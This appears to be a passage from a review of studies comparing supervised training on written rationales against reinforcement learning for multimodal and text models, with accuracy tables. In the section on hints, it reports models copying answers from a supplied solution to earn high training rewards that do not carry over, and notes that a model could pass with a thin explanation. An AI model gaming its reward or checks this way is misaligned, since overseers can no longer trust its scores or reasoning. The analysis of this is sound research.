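In *Reason-RFT*, Tan, Ji and colleagues (2025) compared four ways of training the 2B and 7B versions of Qwen2-VL: on bare answers, on supplied rationales, with reinforcement learning alone, and with a short phase of supplied rationales followed by reinforcement learning. The three tasks were arithmetic about blocks in computer-drawn scenes, geometry, and working out which changes turn one scene into another. They also tested the models on unfamiliar material for each task, which was, respectively, a second set of scenes, a second geometry collection, and the same scenes viewed from the left and the right. The table gives the 7B model's accuracy, with the last column averaged over the two new viewpoints.

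| Training | Counting, familiar | Counting, new | Geometry, familiar | Geometry, new | Changes, familiar | Changes, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.6% | 42.1% | 43.3% | 43.9% | 13.5% | 12.8% |
| Bare answers | 95.0% | 33.9% | 51.3% | 25.4% | 82.2% | 54.6% |
| Supplied rationales | 87.3% | 42.4% | 50.5% | 33.0% | 81.3% | 47.9% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 99.4% | 53.0% | 55.0% | 54.8% | 67.7% | 56.7% |
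| Rationales, then reinforcement learning | 95.6% | 51.0% | 59.3% | 49.3% | 80.0% | 59.0% |

In this comparison, reinforcement learning beat supervised training on written rationales by 9 to 22 points on all three sets of unfamiliar questions. Both kinds of supervised training left the model worse at unfamiliar geometry than it was before training. These results are the strongest controlled evidence that reinforcement learning transfers better than training on written explanations.

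The results were different for the 2B model. On new viewpoints, reinforcement learning alone reached 33.7%, behind training on supplied rationales (43.0%) and on bare answers (49.8%). It also trailed supplied rationales slightly on the new counting scenes. Combining supplied rationales with reinforcement learning scored highest on all three sets of unfamiliar questions, reaching 64.1% on the new viewpoints. The rationales probably led to early successes that the small model seldom reached by itself.

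Some of the new counting questions mix addition and subtraction, which none of the training questions did. The 2B model got 36.8% of these right after training on rationales, but only 5.2% after either reinforcement learning alone or training on bare answers. The 7B model got 33.6% right after training on rationales and 21.2% after reinforcement learning. The written steps apparently gave the models a procedure they could extend to new combinations, a kind of generalization that, according to the slogan, supervised training doesn't produce.

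The choice of rationales greatly affected accuracy. Tan and colleagues repeated the combined training on geometry, but replaced the geometry rationales with ones from a broad mix of visual tasks. Accuracy fell from 59.3% to 42.5% on familiar questions and from 49.3% to 40.3% on new ones. These lower scores were well below those from reinforcement learning alone.

Their accuracy reward gave partial credit for near-miss numbers and partly correct sequences, so it wasn't always right-or-wrong. They didn't grade the explanations. Geometry models that had first copied rationales wrote much longer reasoning than models trained by reinforcement learning alone, but their accuracy rewards during training were similar. Limiting the length of the reasoning did no harm up to a point, so some of the extra text was probably padding learned from the teacher.

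### A teacher that never saw the pictures

In *SFT or RL?* (Chen, Tu and colleagues, 2025), training on supplied rationales harmed the student model. GPT-4o described each picture, and DeepSeek-R1, which can't see images, reasoned from the description. GPT-3.5 then removed phrases that gave this away, such as mentions of a caption, and a checker kept the examples with right answers. The student therefore learned from rationales that read as if DeepSeek-R1 had seen the picture, when it had only read a description. The researchers left one geometry collection out of the supervised data because the descriptions repeatedly included invented details.

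The scores are averages over six tests of visual mathematics and logic.

| Starting model | Training | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | None | 31.8 |
| | 25,000 rationales | 21.6 |
| | 126,000 rationales | 12.7 |
| | GRPO alone | 35.4 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | None | 28.8 |
| | GRPO alone | 32.5 |
| | 25,000 rationales, then GRPO | 19.8 |

Training on more rationales made the 3B model worse, and GRPO couldn't reverse the decline in the 7B model. In a related run with the 3B model, training on 10,000 rationales before GRPO raised the initial reward from 0.05 to about 0.20. But the reward then rose only to about 0.35, while GRPO alone reached about 0.5. Chen and colleagues conclude that the student model had learned "pseudo reasoning", which copies the hesitations and second thoughts of DeepSeek-R1 without their function.

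That may well be right about these rationales, but it is weak evidence about rationales in general. For the smaller sets, the researchers kept the examples that were hardest for similar models to predict, because they believed harder examples teach more. Supervised training pushes a model hardest toward unfamiliar wording on exactly these texts. Training on the full set gave even worse results, so the selection can't be the whole explanation, although the full set also had five times as many examples. The GRPO stage had its own advantages, including a learned reward model for open-ended questions and partial credit for locating objects.

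Results conflict on whether training on written rationales before reinforcement learning helps. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites work in which rationales help mainly when the starting model is weak and can harm a strong one. It also cites evidence that an early checkpoint from supervised training is a better starting point for reinforcement learning than a later one. Both findings are consistent with the successes of training on only a few rationales, such as the handful of explanations that repaired the reasoning of Yu and colleagues' puzzle models.

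### The rebuttals

Several researchers have since argued that supervised training transfers badly because of the data used. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) argues that ordinary supervised training can transfer well with suitable data. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (Lu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives a specific mechanism for multimodal models. With GRPO, a model learns nothing from questions it always gets wrong, but supervised training includes those questions, and they change the model the most.

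To test this, they had the model answer each training question eight times and sorted the questions by the number of right answers. Training Qwen2.5-VL-7B only on the labels of pictures it had always got wrong raised its accuracy on similar photographs by 7 points, but lowered it by 14 points on drawings and other artistic versions of the same objects. They then removed the always-wrong questions from ordinary training. This raised average accuracy on four unfamiliar tests of classifying images and locating objects from 57.6% to 62.1%, compared with 59.5% for GRPO. GRPO took 4.9 times as long as sorting the questions and training on the remaining ones for one task, and 3.2 times as long for the other.

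Those experiments used bare labels, but Lu and colleagues ran one with rationales. It is the closest to a fair comparison among multimodal models because it includes supplied rationales, the model's own filtered rationales and GRPO. They had a large model, GLM-4.5, write solutions to school problems in mathematics and science, and kept those with correct answers. They first trained every version on 400 of these solutions. The scores are averages over six tests.

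| Further training on 6,400 problems | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Supplied rationales | 48.5% | 53.9% |
| Own filtered rationales | 47.6% | 53.2% |
| GRPO | 48.1% | 53.1% |
| Supplied rationales, medium-difficulty problems only | 50.1% | 55.3% |

The first three methods score within a point of each other. This suggests that whether a model learns from written rationales or from rewards matters less for accuracy than which problems it trains on. However, the tests used only multiple-choice questions, and nobody graded the explanations.

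Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) raise a different concern about fair comparison in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, using text-only models. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on twelve sets of questions from other areas. GRPO raised the average score from 33.8 to 43.8, and supervised training on one solution per problem did less well. But GRPO had learned from eight attempts at each problem. When supervised training used the same number of attempts as GRPO, about 138,000 in total, it transferred just as well, and it did better than GRPO when the attempts came from a suitable mixture of authors.

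With one solution per problem, text from a copy of the student model that had gone through reinforcement learning transferred better than text from Qwen3-14B, a larger and stronger model. In the best large mixture, 90% of the text came from that copy. This is good evidence that a model learns more easily from writing close to its own. It is a weaker argument for abandoning reinforcement learning, because the copy had to be trained that way before it could write the text.

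The matched set also included about 98,000 attempts with wrong answers. These helped, perhaps because they contain useful steps, but few people who want trustworthy explanations would train a model to argue for wrong conclusions. Part of the measured transfer also has little to do with reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, the model trained on one Qwen3-14B solution per problem scored 1.1%. This is far below random guessing, so the model was evidently failing to give answers that the grader could parse.

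### Own explanations, including for the wrong options

Training a model on its own rationales avoids the cost of an outside author and the mismatch in style. In *See, Think, Learn*, Sharma, Gupta and Sadbhawna adapted the STaR procedure to images. The model describes the picture, reasons, and then answers, and they keep the responses with right answers. For each question the model answered correctly, they also tell it the right answer and ask it to explain why every other option is wrong. For the shoulder scan, the model might reject a fracture because the outline of the bone is smooth. They fine-tune the model on both kinds of text and repeat the process for six or seven rounds.

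The questions came with human-written rationales, so all three supervised baselines can be compared on them, though this comparison does not include reinforcement learning. LLaVA-v1.5-7B is an older and weaker model than Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

| Training | LLaVA, language | LLaVA, common sense | Qwen, language | Qwen, common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 57.6% | 72.5% | 82.2% |
| Bare answers | 46.9% | 60.2% | 79.2% | 82.4% |
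| Own rationales (STaR) | 48.8% | 65.0% | 80.6% | 81.5% |
| Own rationales (See-Think-Learn) | 55.9% | 67.2% | 86.4% | 84.3% |
| Human rationales | 66.8% | 60.4% | 73.0% | 78.7% |

The weaker model scored about 20 points higher on the language questions when trained on human rationales than when trained on bare answers. The stronger model did worse with rationales than with bare answers in both subjects, and on common sense it did worse than with no training. Explanations that are good for a reader can evidently be poor training data for a model that already has its own way of reaching the answer.

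The explanations of wrong options account for much of the improvement over STaR. Without them, LLaVA scored 48.3% on the language questions and 64.6% on common sense. They also multiply the training data, since a question with four options yields three extra texts. Sharma and colleagues didn't test whether the same amount of other text would have helped as much.

Three annotators also compared the explanations themselves. For each question, they saw the picture, the question and one rationale from each method, without knowing which method had produced which. They preferred See-Think-Learn's rationales 35% more often than STaR's. The comparison used 150 questions per subject that both methods had answered correctly, so better accuracy can't explain the preference. Greater detail might explain it, since the required description makes the rationales longer.

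### Rationales as hints and as yardsticks

A supplied rationale can also serve as a hint rather than a text to copy. In Phan and colleagues' method, the model first tries every question unaided. If all its attempts at a question fail, the next pass through the data includes the first part of the reference solution as a hint. Each further failure adds a part to the hint, and each success removes one. The model uses the hint to write its own solution. If that solution scores higher than every unaided attempt, the model is trained to produce it from the question alone, alongside the usual reinforcement learning.

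The gain comes from finding right answers that would otherwise never appear. If an unaided attempt succeeds with probability p and a guided one with probability s, the chance of at least one success in K unaided and M guided attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K · (1 − s)^M

Suppose an unaided attempt has a 1% chance of success (p) and a guided attempt has a 30% chance (s). The chance of at least one success is 7.7% with eight unaided attempts and 77% with four unaided and four guided attempts.

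In the simulation with faulty references, this method solved 99.5% of the new hard problems because it discarded guided solutions that ended in wrong answers. When the model always saw the whole solution, it copied the answer from the hint, and without the hint its accuracy fell to the 1% expected from guessing. Real multimodal models that always had the full solution behaved similarly. They answered in a few tokens and earned high training rewards that didn't carry over to questions without hints.

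On the mathematics questions in MathVista, a test of reasoning about pictures, Qwen2-VL-7B scored 41.1% without training, 64.1% after supervised training on text-only rationales, and 73.7% with adaptive hints. With these hints, the 2B model reached GRPO's final accuracy in about a third as many steps. But the method checks only the answer of a guided solution. Late in the process the hint may contain that answer, so the model could pass by writing a thin explanation and copying the letter. Phan and colleagues didn't grade the explanations to see how often this happens.

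Written rationales can also be used to score the reasoning a model writes for itself. *Audio-DeepThinker* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a model extra reward when its reasoning about a recording resembles a reference rationale. A language model scores how well the logic and key steps match, and a second score measures the similarity between numerical representations of the two texts. The extra reward is the average of the two scores, and only right answers earn it. For example, scores of 0.6 and 0.8 add 0.7 to the reward for a right answer.

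They tested the reward on Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B-Instruct, and a separate score from an audio reasoning competition measured the logic and completeness of the reasoning.

| Reward | Accuracy | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 70.1% | – |
| Correctness and format | 70.5% | 49.2% |
| Plus consistency and a reward for when to think | 71.7% | 57.4% |
| Plus consistency and similarity to a reference | 73.1% | 64.3% |

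This is one of the few experiments that grade explanations under a nearly pure correctness reward, and those explanations scored worst. Replacing the reward for when to think with the similarity reward raised the reasoning score by 7 points; both runs used the consistency reward. A second stage of training on harder recordings brought the results to 74.0% and 65.3%. On another audio test, MMAU, the first stage alone lowered accuracy from 77.8% to 77.1%.

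He et al. never train the model to copy a rationale, but they grade its output against a written one for every training question. Their description of the reasoning as emerging from pure reinforcement learning is therefore true only in the sense that the model does no copying. DeepSeek V3.1 wrote the rationales from a caption and the right answer, without access to the recording, so the reward can favour invented details. The study also didn't train a version of the model directly on the same rationales, so it can't show whether grading against a rationale works better than copying it.

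### The best case for each side

The case for training on written rationales is strongest when users want the explanation itself. A hospital may want every report to rule out certain diagnoses in a certain order. A few hundred good examples can teach a model to do that, but a correctness reward encourages it only if it leads to more right answers. Examples also help keep explanations readable, and they can teach steps that the starting model never takes. Critics of supervised training have often tested it with bare labels, with one solution per problem, or with rationales written by a model that couldn't see the picture.

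The case for rewarding only correct answers is strongest where good written rationales don't exist, as in much of medicine. Without a teacher, the model can't copy details that a teacher made up, and training discourages mistakes in its own explanations that lead to wrong answers. Training on written rationales also gives no more assurance that the explanation produced the answer, because a model can learn to repeat a radiologist's reasoning and separately learn to recognise the answer from the image.

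The table compares the methods using evidence from multimodal models, and includes a label where the only evidence comes from text-only models. "No good evidence" means no experiment covered here provides a usable comparison.

| Training | Accuracy | Transfer | Explanation quality | Readability | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answers | High on familiar questions | Often poor; better without the hardest questions | Teaches no explanations | Does not apply | Labels, little computing |
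| Own filtered rationales | Usually above bare answers | About equal to GRPO in one study | People preferred those from See-Think-Learn to STaR's; no good evidence against GRPO | No good evidence | Labels, repeated sampling |
| Supplied rationales | From large gains to severe losses, depending on the fit | Below GRPO in one study at 7B, about equal in another | No good evidence against GRPO | Better than a correctness reward for two of three small text models | Labels, an author, little computing |
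| Correctness reward | Good if the model sometimes succeeds | Best at 7B on two of three tasks, weaker at 2B | Little gain on memes; lowest reasoning score in the audio study | Can deteriorate, mainly in text-only studies | Labels, heavy computing |
| Rationales, then reinforcement learning | Good with rationales from the same task, poor with badly matched ones | Best at 2B | More informative reasoning on text puzzles | Better in DeepSeek-R1, a text model, with human-edited examples | Labels, an author, heavy computing |
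| Hints after failure | Above supplied rationales in one study | Above GRPO in one text-only study | No good evidence | No good evidence | Labels, an author, heavy computing |
| Reward for similarity to a reference | Three points above no training in one audio study | Mixed | Highest reasoning score in the same study | No good evidence | Labels, an author, a judge model, heavy computing |
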